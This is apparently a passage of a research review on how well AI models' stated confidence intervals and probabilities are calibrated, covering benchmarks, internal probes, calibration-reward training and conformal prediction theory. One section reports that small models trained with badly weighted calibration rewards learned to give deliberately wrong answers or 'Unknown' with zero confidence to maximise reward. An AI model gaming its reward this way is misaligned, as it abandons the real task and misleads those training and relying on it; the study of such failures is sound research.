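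On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close to calibration, giving an average probability of 53.5% when the correct average was 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models gave 66.5% when the correct average was 52.8%. The reasoning models' success contrasts with the very low coverage in the other tests, probably because most of the uncertainty in LifeEval comes from differences between people's lifespans. Life tables describe those differences, and the models may have seen the tables in training. The uncertainty in a question about an obscure statistic comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, which no table describes.

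### Whether more reasoning helps

Several companies let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Qin and Andriushchenko tested the effect on coverage at the 90% level, with background text but no search:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
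| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Only the seven-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce between two separate sets of 1,000 questions. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning on population statistics. It made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly change coverage. Renda and colleagues found that changing o4-mini's reasoning effort had no important effect. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests confidence in single answers rather than intervals. GPT-5's calibration error on that test was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard effort and 0.076 at high effort. These differences are within the variation between runs.

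Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in both of the interval studies whose results seem to conflict. Its median error on population statistics stayed at about 23% at every level of effort, while its coverage on news forecasts rose with more effort. This suggests the type of question matters. When a model has background text about a forecast, it can compare past figures and consider what might change. More reasoning may help little when the model is asked for a statistic it has never seen.

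The results of Bahaj and colleagues fit this explanation. When they told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, its average coverage rose from 68% to 80% on exam questions, many of which can presumably be worked out, but only from 18% to 20% on company finances. GPT-3.5-turbo barely improved. Higher coverage on the exam questions didn't always mean better calibration, because coverage rose at every confidence level. For the 60% intervals, it was already too high at 69% and rose to 81%. The model probably got more answers right without getting any better at judging its uncertainty. When the team instead showed GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals and asked for a better one, coverage on exam questions fell from 68% to 59%.

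Missing answers can also distort comparisons between effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out of its token allowance and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions about population statistics. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort, it answered every question, with a median error of 24.2%. The low-effort figure probably came from an easier set of questions, so the fourfold difference is not good evidence that more reasoning made the model worse.

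### Faults in the tests

Wrong answer keys lower measured coverage. If a share w of the keys is wrong and every wrong key falls outside the interval, a calibrated system's 90% intervals will have a measured coverage of 0.9 × (1 − w). About 12% of the keys in QuantSightBench would have to be wrong to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.1%. That is possible for questions that software wrote from news articles. But the best result on population statistics was 44% coverage for 95% intervals, and 54% of the keys would have to be wrong to explain that. Wrong keys also can't explain most of the gap between the best and worst models, because those models answered the same questions. Leban and colleagues set the true effects in their test themselves, so it has no wrong keys, yet coverage was only 39%.

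An answer key can also be slightly wrong because it comes from a sample. Hobor and colleagues required a minimum sample for each group, for example 500 responses, which gives a percentage a standard error of up to 2.2 points. If a model's 95% intervals extended 4.4 points on each side and were perfectly calibrated for the whole population, they would contain the sample percentage only about 83% of the time. Sampling error therefore matters for a model with narrow intervals, but coverage would fall to 44% only with far more noise or far narrower intervals.

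The choice of questions is a more serious problem for forecasts. QuantSightBench takes its questions from newspapers, which are more likely to report surprising figures. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value for 90% of all figures, but a figure outside its interval is k times as likely to become a question as one inside. Measured coverage is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1k), which is 82% if k is 2 and 75% if k is 3. The second result is about the same as GPT-5.4's. A moderate preference for surprising figures could therefore explain the entire gap between measured coverage and 90% for the best models, though not for the worst. It is unclear how strong the preference is.

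Some of the questions may be easier because their answers were public before the forecasting period began. This seems true of two of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print. One asks about a climate finance commitment that governments agreed in 2024, and the other about the number of deaths in an air crash in June 2025. A model that knows or finds such an answer can give a narrow interval with little risk of missing the true value.

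Renda and colleagues also selected for unusual answers. To avoid asking about trivial differences, they kept a subgroup only if its average differed from the overall average by at least a set margin. If a model sensibly guesses that most subgroups are close to the overall average, its intervals will miss the true value more often on these subgroups than on subgroups chosen at random.

Related questions make the results less certain but don't bias them. The 2,231 intervals in Leban and colleagues' study cover only a little over 60 different tasks, because twelve models each did the exams three times. *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs* is a small test in which models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, give 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the number of species in each of 54 groups of birds. Some of the groups contain others, so a mistake about a genus may also affect the answer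 for its family. Its author estimates that telling those two models apart would take more than 3,000 questions.

Showing that a model falls well short of 90% takes much less data. Even if the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench were related closely enough to give only as much information as 100 independent ones, a calibrated system would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of scoring 79% or lower. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and the selection of newsworthy figures is a better one.

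### What would settle the question

For now, users have good reason not to take the stated confidence level literally. On questions like those in QuantSightBench, "90%" intervals from one of the better models have contained the true value roughly 75% of the time. Intervals for obscure statistics and for effects estimated from noisy data have contained it much less often. The results on data analysis include models from the second half of 2026, while those on forecasts and population statistics come from earlier models.

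In a better test of forecasts, researchers would choose the questions before anyone knows which answers will be surprising. They could list every figure that national statistics offices are due to publish over the next three months and draw 1,000 at random, with limits on how many come from the same release. In each prompt, they would give the units and ask for a range with a stated chance, such as 50%, 80%, 90% or 95%, of containing the published figure. Half the prompts could use the phrase "confidence interval" instead, to find out whether models take it to mean a survey's margin of error.

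If the leading models' coverage were within two or three percentage points of every confidence level in each of the four areas (prices, jobs, health and trade), users could rely on the stated confidence of their intervals for official statistics. Coverage of about 75% at the 90% level would show that the shortfall in QuantSightBench didn't come mainly from newsworthy questions. Coverage close to 90% at that level, but far from the stated level at 50% or 95%, would mean that the models had learned roughly how wide a typical interval should be but not how to adjust the width to the confidence level.

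## Whether a model can detect its own error and learn to report it

Users can widen every interval a model gives, but a model that gave wide intervals exactly when its answer was likely to be far off would be more useful. This requires an internal signal that varies with the size of the model's error, and training that connects this signal to the bounds the model writes, but sceptics doubt that models have either.

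### The case for doubt

A language model writes an interval such as "40 to 60" one token at a time, like any other text. It first learns to predict the next token in documents written by people. This training rewards accurate token probabilities, so if the documents disagree about a city's population, the model should spread its probability over the figures they give. But this training never compares the bounds the model writes with the true value. The model learns to write the bounds a person would probably have written, perhaps round numbers 10% either side of the estimate.

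Later training can worsen a model's calibration. Companies improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and rewarded answers become more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets none. The team used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% of the test questions correctly. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 37 percentage points, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

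Some models do better than this without special training. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to models from two families. The models' stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. Scoring each answer by its agreement with three further answers to the same question ranked the right answer higher only 77% to 79% of the time. These figures are rough because they rest on nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. Switching between equivalent prompts also changed the stated confidence in a fixed answer by 4 to 8 points on average. Still, the stated confidence clearly contained some information about errors, and the interval widths in QuantSightBench may have too.

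A model could learn to sound less confident about obscure battles than about capital cities without being able to detect its own error, because human writing shows which kinds of fact people are unsure of. To find out whether a model can detect its own error, researchers have to look inside it or change its training.

### Signals inside the model

Piskorz and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's activations, on Llama-2-7B. The probe read the activations before the model had written any digits, and the spread it predicted closely followed the spread of 100 answers the model gave. The model's uncertainty about its next number is therefore present in its activations before it answers, so a stated interval could in principle report that uncertainty.

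That uncertainty may have little to do with error. Because Piskorz and colleagues measured coverage on the model's own answers, a probe could score perfectly even if the model was always wrong. Suppose the model's answers to each question are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while the true values are normally distributed around the centres of those distributions with a standard deviation of 2. A perfect probe's 90% intervals would extend 1.645 on each side of the centre and contain 90% of the model's answers but only 59% of the true values.

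The team compared the probes with true values only for single-number predictions. The mean squared error was about 0.056 both for the probes' predictions and for the average of the model's own answers. The probe thus recovered the model's estimate, including its errors. It is still unknown whether the spread matched the size of those errors.

Even the spread of the model's own answers was hard to predict on unfamiliar data. On about 45,000 real series from 31 collections, a probe trained on series from all the collections produced 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the model's answers. Coverage fell to 82.1% for collections left out of training. A probe trained only on synthetic series reached 67.7%, perhaps because the real values ranged from thousandths to trillions.

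A probe can learn about error only if its training includes true answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event would turn out to be correct. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model specialized in forecasting, and two general models from the GLM family. The probes were much better calibrated than the confidence the same models stated, so the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence left out. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that a Gemma model computes its confidence while it is answering, before anyone asks for it.

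This is the best evidence against the sceptic, but the probes for the GLM models learned from 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes. With that many examples, a probe might learn that the model does badly on, say, election margins, and then recognize such questions from the activations. Someone could learn the same thing from the questions without seeing the activations. The forecasts were also short written answers, so the probes predicted whether an answer was right rather than how far off a number was.

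A user who wants to know why an interval is wide can't rely on the model's explanation either. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to match.

### A model that sees part of its own distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for why models state such narrow intervals even if they contain information about their uncertainty. They suggest that a model has a full distribution F for the answer, but each time someone asks, it uses a random slice of F as if it were the whole distribution. The slice always contains the same share of the probability, β, and is equally likely to start at any point where it fits.

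Suppose F is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and β is 0.6. For one query, the model might use only the slice from 0 to 60 and give its central 90% interval as 3 to 57. For another, it might use the slice from 40 to 100 and give 43 to 97. Each interval contains only 54% of the full distribution.

In general, if a share I of F's probability lies below the slice, then a share I + βα/2 lies below the interval's lower bound and I + β(1 − α/2) lies below its upper bound. The interval therefore contains β(1 − α) of the distribution. If F is calibrated, this is also the interval's coverage, and it approaches β as the requested level approaches 100%. With β at 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% for 90% intervals, 62% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on order-of-magnitude puzzles was 63%, 59% and 64%, respectively.

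The formula is less accurate at lower confidence levels. Under it, coverage should be more than 1.5 times as high for 95% intervals as for 60% intervals, but Bahaj and colleagues found almost no change in GPT-4o-mini's coverage between those levels. On exam questions, its 60% intervals had 69% coverage, which is impossible under the hypothesis if F is calibrated. A simpler explanation that fits both studies is that the requested level has little effect on this small model's intervals.

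If the hypothesis is right, a user can undo the narrowing by asking the same question many times and combining the intervals. For a 90% interval, the user takes the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. In the example, the lower bounds are spread evenly from 3 to 43 and the upper bounds from 57 to 97. The quantiles are therefore 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5 and 57 + 0.95 × 40 = 95. The pooled interval, 5 to 95, is the correct 90% interval for F. Averaging the bounds would give 23 to 77, which still contains only 54% of F.

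The proof works the same way for any continuous F whose possible values form a single unbroken range. Measured by the share of F below it, the lower bound is equally likely to be anywhere from αβ/2 to αβ/2 + (1 − β). The α/2 quantile of that range is

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

β cancels out, so the user doesn't need to know it. A symmetrical calculation gives 1 − α/2 for the upper bound. With β at 0.65, a hundred repetitions would fix the lower bound's position in F with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

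Epstein and colleagues prove this result but report no experiment that tests it. The result depends heavily on the slices being equally likely to start anywhere. If the slice were always the middle one, from 20 to 80, the model would answer 23 to 77 every time and pooling would change nothing. A tendency towards the middle seems plausible, since likely answers presumably come up more often than unlikely ones.

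An appendix to the same paper suggests that written reasoning causes the narrowing. One puzzle is to estimate the weight of all the ants on Earth. A model might start from the number of ants per person on one run and the number per square kilometre on another, and reach different answers. Each line of reasoning leaves little doubt about its conclusion, so an interval written after it doesn't reflect the disagreement between the two answers.

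Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that an answer's token probabilities depend on the text before them, so the same effect can distort them too. Damani and colleagues found that these probabilities overstated accuracy on HotpotQA by about as much as stated confidence did, and they explain that the model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, before it writes those tokens. The forecasting models are a counterexample, because Sarfati and colleagues could recover most of the final answers and their confidence before any reasoning began, so the reasoning can't have done much to narrow the uncertainty.

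At best, pooling recovers F, the model's belief, which may be wrong. Pooling can't help a model that misremembers a city's population the same way every time. Epstein and colleagues built 99% intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, and these had 90% coverage, compared with 64% for the intervals the model wrote. If token probabilities measure F, then roughly 26 of the missing 35 percentage points come from the model failing to report its belief, and the other nine from the belief itself.

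### Why the interval score rewards honest bounds

Training can go further than pooling, because it can score the model's bounds against true values. The interval score is a natural choice because it is proper, which a short piece of calculus shows. If the true value y has a continuous distribution F, the expected score is

E = (u − l) + (2/α) × (average distance of y below l) + (2/α) × (average distance of y above u),

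where the distance counts as zero whenever y isn't beyond that bound. Raising l by a tiny amount makes the interval narrower by that amount. It also adds the same amount to the miss distance whenever y is below l, which happens with probability F(l). Applying the same reasoning to u gives

dE/dl = −1 + (2/α)F(l)

dE/du = 1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)).

Both derivatives are zero when F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2. Each goes from negative to positive as its bound rises, so this point is a minimum. For a 90% interval, the penalty for a miss is 20 times the distance between the truth and the nearest bound, so raising the lower bound stops helping once the truth lies below it 5% of the time.

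For a forecaster, F is a belief. In training, the reward is averaged over questions with known answers, so F is the actual distribution of true values among questions the model can't tell apart. The best bounds are therefore the quantiles of that distribution. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes the cities it misremembers from the ones it remembers correctly, the reward can teach it only one interval width for both.

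Piskorz and colleagues trained their probe with a closely related score, the pinball loss. For a quantile at level τ, the loss is the distance between y and the estimate, multiplied by τ when y is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when y is below it. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for the two bounds. They used the model's own answers as y, so the probe learned to predict quantiles of those answers. With the true next values as y, the same loss would have trained it to predict quantiles of the true values.

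### Rewards for an answer with a stated confidence

Most research on training for calibration has used single answers, each with a probability of being right. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

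c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then measured calibration error on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science:

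| Training | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average on the six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53 points | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 37 points | 46 points |
| Correctness only, plus a separate model trained to judge confidence | 7 points | 24 points |
| RLCR | 3 points | 21 points |

The RLCR model was almost as accurate as the model trained only for correctness, answering 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly compared with 63.0%. The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error by only three points, to 34, while the RLCR model had an error of only nine points when it skipped the analysis.

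The sceptic was therefore right about ordinary training, but a model can be trained to report its chance of being right on questions like those it trained on. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model did better than before, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still large, at 21 points. Its confidences in competing answers added up to about one on HotpotQA and to more than one on other datasets.

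If the reward is badly weighted, it can favor deliberate wrong answers. With the Brier score alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p), which is zero if the answer is certain to be wrong. A model can then get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier score in RLCR changes the best expected reward from p² to p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is between zero and one half, so on hard questions a model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero.

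Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that small models do learn these tricks. With the Brier score alone, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell to nearly zero on all four sets of questions. With the doubled weight, it fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions in a version of HotpotQA and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it fell from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to nearly zero. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

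A model that gives an answer and a confidence chooses the claim on which it will be judged, so it can choose one that is certainly false. Training on intervals should avoid this problem, because the question fixes the quantity and the model can only choose the bounds. The interval score could therefore serve as the whole reward, as long as refusing to answer scores worse than giving a very wide interval. For answers of very different sizes, the score would have to use logarithms, as in QuantSightBench.

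Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that all favor honest reports in theory but penalize mistakes differently. Some penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. After training, the models' remaining errors mostly leaned in the direction that was penalized less. By the same reasoning, training on the interval score, where lower is better, should leave intervals a little too wide. If the truth follows a normal distribution, making each side of a 90% interval half a standard deviation too short raises the expected score by 0.67 standard deviations, while making each side too long by the same amount raises it by 0.39.

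### Training on distributions and numbers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. In one example, a model gives a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood a 40% chance of having tuberculosis, 30% pneumonia and 30% bronchitis. When only one answer can be right, the training requires the probabilities to add up to no more than one, so the list works as a distribution. If a model listed powers of ten this way for an order-of-magnitude puzzle, a reader could work out an interval from the list. On medical diagnoses, though, the first answer on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer.

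Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, worked with numbers directly. A common reward for numerical answers is minus the squared error of each one. A model does best under this reward by giving the same number every time, which removes the spread that an interval would need. Park and colleagues instead had the model answer each question 12 times and scored the answers as a group:

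reward = −(average distance from the answers to the truth) + ½ × (average distance between the answers).

The group reward is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for whole distributions. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the group reward would fall without it. In the paper's example, the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error penalizes the 8 most. Under the group reward, the 8 receives 0.36 and the 3 only 0.11, because the 8 is the only answer above the truth and the 3 adds little when the 4 is already in the group.

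Tests of the method used Qwen3-4B and five datasets on the speed and memory use of computer programs and the properties of molecules. The coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for a model trained to imitate the correct answers and 42 for one rewarded by squared error. All three figures come after a further correction that rescaled the spread, so they don't show what training achieves alone. The intervals came from the spread of repeated answers, not from bounds the model was asked to write. The model had also trained on each kind of task in the tests.

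No published study appears to have rewarded a language model with the interval score for the bounds it writes. The closest is a comparison by Park and colleagues, who added a layer that outputs numbers instead of text and trained it with the pinball loss. Its estimates were less accurate than those from the group reward, with an error of 0.920 versus 0.776 on lipophilicity, a chemical property. The comparison covers only the accuracy of the estimates, not the calibration of the quantiles.

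### What models learn when they learn confidence

A model could be well calibrated on familiar questions because it recognizes its own errors or because it has learned which topics it is bad at. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate these possibilities. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability was 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 for a probe trained together with the model.

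The team then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency measures how far the model's probability is concentrated on one option, right or wrong, so a model that reliably picks the same wrong option has high consistency and almost no accuracy. On medical topics absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

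The same pattern appeared across models and datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. The further a test question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency. Consistency tracking appeared early in training, while accuracy tracking developed later and stayed close to the training topics.

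Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, but can learn how often it is right only from its record on similar questions, much as an outside observer would. A false belief acquired from training data may produce the same internal state as a true one, so they suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from that state. This may also explain why RLCR calibration was nearly perfect on HotpotQA and much weaker elsewhere.

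These models were small and answered without reasoning. A larger model could calculate a figure in two ways and detect that the results disagree, which might expose an error that recall alone would miss. Meyer and colleagues also found that stated confidence did better than agreement between samples, which suggests that it reflected more than consistency. However, three extra samples give only a crude measure of consistency, and the trivia questions may have been familiar.

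If the finding carries over to intervals, a model trained with the interval score would learn how large its errors usually are on familiar topics. On unfamiliar topics, its interval widths would follow the spread of its own answers, perhaps multiplied by a factor that worked in training. Tripling the width would help with many questions, but if the model's interval for a city of 3 million people were 1.9 to 2.1 million, tripling would only widen it to 1.7 to 2.3 million, which still excludes the true population.

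### A test for consistent errors

Coverage on new topics can't show whether a model detects its own errors, because a model that had learned to triple the width of every interval might reach 90% coverage without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to take questions that the model answers nearly the same way every time and check whether its intervals are wider when that answer is wrong.

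Researchers could train a model to write 90% intervals for populations and prices, using the interval score on the logarithms of those quantities, and test it on subjects absent from training, such as ecology and medicine. For each test question, they would collect 100 separate estimates from the model and keep the questions where nearly all the estimates agreed to within 10%. Some of these consistent estimates would be close to the truth and others far off. If the intervals were equally wide in both groups, the model would be reporting only how consistent its answers were.

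Wider intervals for the wrong answers would be evidence of error detection, but the model might still be recognizing difficult kinds of question. To test this, the researchers could give a second model the test questions and the first model's record on populations and prices, then ask it to predict the first model's errors. If the first model's interval widths tracked its errors no better than these predictions did, it would have no special access to its own mistakes, and its intervals on a new subject would need correcting with known answers from that subject. If the widths tracked the errors better, even where the model's estimates all agreed, users would have a reason to trust a narrow interval on a subject where nobody had checked the model's answers.

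## Whether average coverage says anything about a single answer

Suppose 80% of the questions a model is asked are easy and 20% are hard. Its 90% intervals contain the true value for all of the easy questions and half of the hard ones. Coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, so the model would pass an audit of average coverage, even though none of its intervals has a 90% chance of being right. The chance is 100% for an easy question and 50% for a hard one.

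The 90% is still the right figure for someone whose question comes at random from the same list and who can't tell easy questions from hard ones. But users usually know something about their own questions, so they would rather have conditional coverage, which is coverage among questions that share certain features or, at the extreme, for one particular question.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of patients were under 25, the ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall by being right for every older patient and wrong for every younger one. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method with a 10% error rate for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could object to calling the error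 rate 5%. The men's intervals miss too often, and the women's are probably wider than they need to be.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Berger uses a classical example to show how an average can mislead even when the mathematics is exact. Two instruments measure an unknown number, and each reading is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the readings differ, the true number is halfway between them. If they agree, the true number is 1 above or 1 below the shared reading, and the procedure always guesses 1 below.

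If the true number is 50, there are four equally likely pairs of readings:

| Readings | Procedure's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 49 and 51 | 50 | Yes |
| 51 and 49 | 50 | Yes |
| 51 and 51 | 50 | Yes |
| 49 and 49 | 48 | No |

The procedure is right 75% of the time, whatever the true number is. But nobody who had seen the readings would report 75% confidence, because the answer is certainly right if the readings differ and has only a 50% chance of being right if they agree.

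Berger's conditional frequentism reports 100% confidence when the readings differ and 50% when they agree. The reported confidence averages 75%, so it passes the same long-run test as a constant report of 75%. Berger compares the two reports by squared error, as in the Brier score (lower is better). The constant report averages ¾ × 0.25² + ¼ × 0.75² = 3/16. The conditional report scores 0 when the readings differ and 0.25 when they agree, for an average of 2/16.

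A language model's stated confidence could depend on the evidence in the same way. In QuantSightBench, for example, coverage was much lower on questions where the model searched five times than where it searched once. A system could report a separate percentage for each number of searches, if those percentages stayed accurate on new questions.

In Berger's example, the difference between the readings captures everything relevant about the strength of the evidence. Berger says that such a quantity is generally very difficult to find, and that conditional frequentist theory is underdeveloped as a result. For a language model, candidates include the number of searches, the subject, the interval's width and the agreement between repeated answers, each of which would divide the questions differently.

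### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

A guarantee of 90% coverage for every individual input would remove the need to choose among these quantities. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee without assumptions about the data, adapting an argument by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a method learns from a finite number of past cases and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, however inputs and outcomes are related. If the inputs are continuous, so that the same exact value never comes up twice, the method must give an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α (90% for 90% coverage) at almost every input.

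The proof uses a hypothetical change too small to detect in the past cases. Suppose a method has 1,000 past patients to learn from and, for patients of certain ages, gives a finite interval 15% of the time. Because age is measured with unlimited precision, we can pick a set of those ages so small that only one patient in a million belongs to it. The chance that the past cases include such a patient is below 0.1%.

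In a second hypothetical world, the only difference is that outcomes for patients in that small set are spread over a range far wider than the method's finite intervals. The past cases almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method still gives these patients finite intervals about 15% of the time. Nearly all of those intervals miss, so the miss rate for these patients is above 10%, which breaks a guarantee that was supposed to hold in every possible world.

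Assumptions about the data can rule out the second world. Vovk notes that useful methods with conditional coverage exist for data that follow a linear model with normally distributed errors. For cases without such assumptions, *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, examines whether protecting only large groups is more realistic. The requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. One crude solution is to give everyone a 99.5% interval. At most 0.5% of all patients then get a wrong interval, and even if they all belong to one group containing 10% of patients, that group's miss rate is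 only 5%.

They proved that when the features are continuous, no method can produce intervals much narrower on average than those from this kind of crude solution. With normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval. A conformal correction at 99.5% also needs at least 199 past cases to give a finite interval, compared with 19 at 95%. The requirement is so hard to meet because "every group" includes groups made up of just the inputs where the intervals tend to fail.

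### Coverage within named groups

Guarantees become affordable once someone names the groups to protect. If the groups don't overlap, a separate conformal cut-off for each one is enough.

Vovk tested a spam filter with a permitted error rate of 5%. The filter gave each message a set of possible labels, and it made an error when the set left out the right one. With a single cut-off, the filter erred on 5.8% of messages overall, but on 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email. With separate cut-offs for the two labels, the error rates were 5.2% and 5.1%.

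Separate guarantees for each group require a lot of data, since Vovk advises against letting a typical group have fewer than about 100 past cases. A company that wants a guarantee for each combination of 8 subjects and 20 countries would have 160 groups and need about 16,000 questions with known answers.

It could instead require coverage within each subject and within each country, which makes 28 groups, but each question would then belong to two of them. Foygel Barber and colleagues handle this overlap by calculating a cut-off for each group and using the largest that applies. If health questions need a correction of 9 points and questions about poor countries need 14, a health question about a poor country gets 14. This maintains coverage in both groups but can make the intervals much wider than necessary.

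### Coverage over chosen features

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlapping groups more efficiently by replacing the single cut-off with a formula. For example, the cut-off might be 8 points, plus 6 if the country is poor and 3 if the question is about health, so a health question about a poor country gets 17. The method calculates the 8, 6 and 3 from past cases.

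The guarantee comes from a different way of writing conditional coverage. Let "hit" be 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be a weight that depends on the question's features. The aim is that

average of f × (hit − (1 − α)) = 0

for every f in a chosen class. If f is always 1, this is ordinary average coverage. If f is 1 for health questions and 0 for all others, it is coverage on health questions. Requiring the equation for every possible f would mean coverage at every individual input, which the impossibility theorem rules out. The user therefore chooses a limited class of weights.

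To find the formula, the method minimizes the pinball loss over the past scores and the new question's score. The new score is unknown, so the method in effect tries each possible answer and keeps those whose score doesn't exceed the resulting cut-off. At the minimum, a small change to the "health" term can't reduce the loss, so 90% of the health questions, old and new together, have scores within their cut-offs, apart from a small discrepancy for scores exactly at the cut-off. The new question is exchangeable with the old ones, so if it is a health question, its interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

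In this example, the guarantee holds for health questions and for questions about poor countries, but not for health questions about poor countries. To extend it to those, the user would have to add a term for the combination.

Every added term has a cost. With n past cases, coverage in a group is at least 1 − α, and it can exceed that level by up to

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of questions),

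provided that the scores are continuous. With 999 past questions and three groups, a group containing 10% of the questions has coverage between 90% and 93%. With 50 groups, the formula allows an excess of 50 points, so it no longer rules out 100% coverage and needlessly wide intervals. Gibbs and colleagues also describe a randomized version with exactly 90% coverage in every group. But once there are more terms than past cases, the formula can fit every score perfectly, and the interval without randomization becomes the whole number line.

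### Coverage among similar questions

Users who don't want to name groups can calibrate on the past questions most similar to the new one, but this helps only if similar questions have similar errors. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists fitting the distribution of outcomes as another partial way around the impossibility result, alongside groups and chosen weights.

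Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, analysed a method that picks a random point near the new case and gives weight only to past cases close to that point. The random choice preserves the ordinary guarantee of average coverage even if the assumption about similar cases is false. If the assumption is true, and past cases are reasonably common everywhere, then with high probability the error in coverage near the chosen point is at most a constant times roughly

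h^β + 1/√(n·h^d).

Here h is the radius of the neighbourhood, n is the number of past cases and d is the number of features. The exponent β, at most 1, describes how smoothly errors change from one case to the next. A smaller radius makes the past cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them. With the best radius, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)), apart from logarithmic factors.

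The number of past cases needed rises steeply with the number of features. With β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many cases for one feature, about 4,100 times as many for ten, and 17 billion times as many for 32. Language-model studies often measure the similarity of prompts with embeddings, which are lists of hundreds of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This guarantee would be of little use in those studies unless the embeddings were first reduced to a few numbers.

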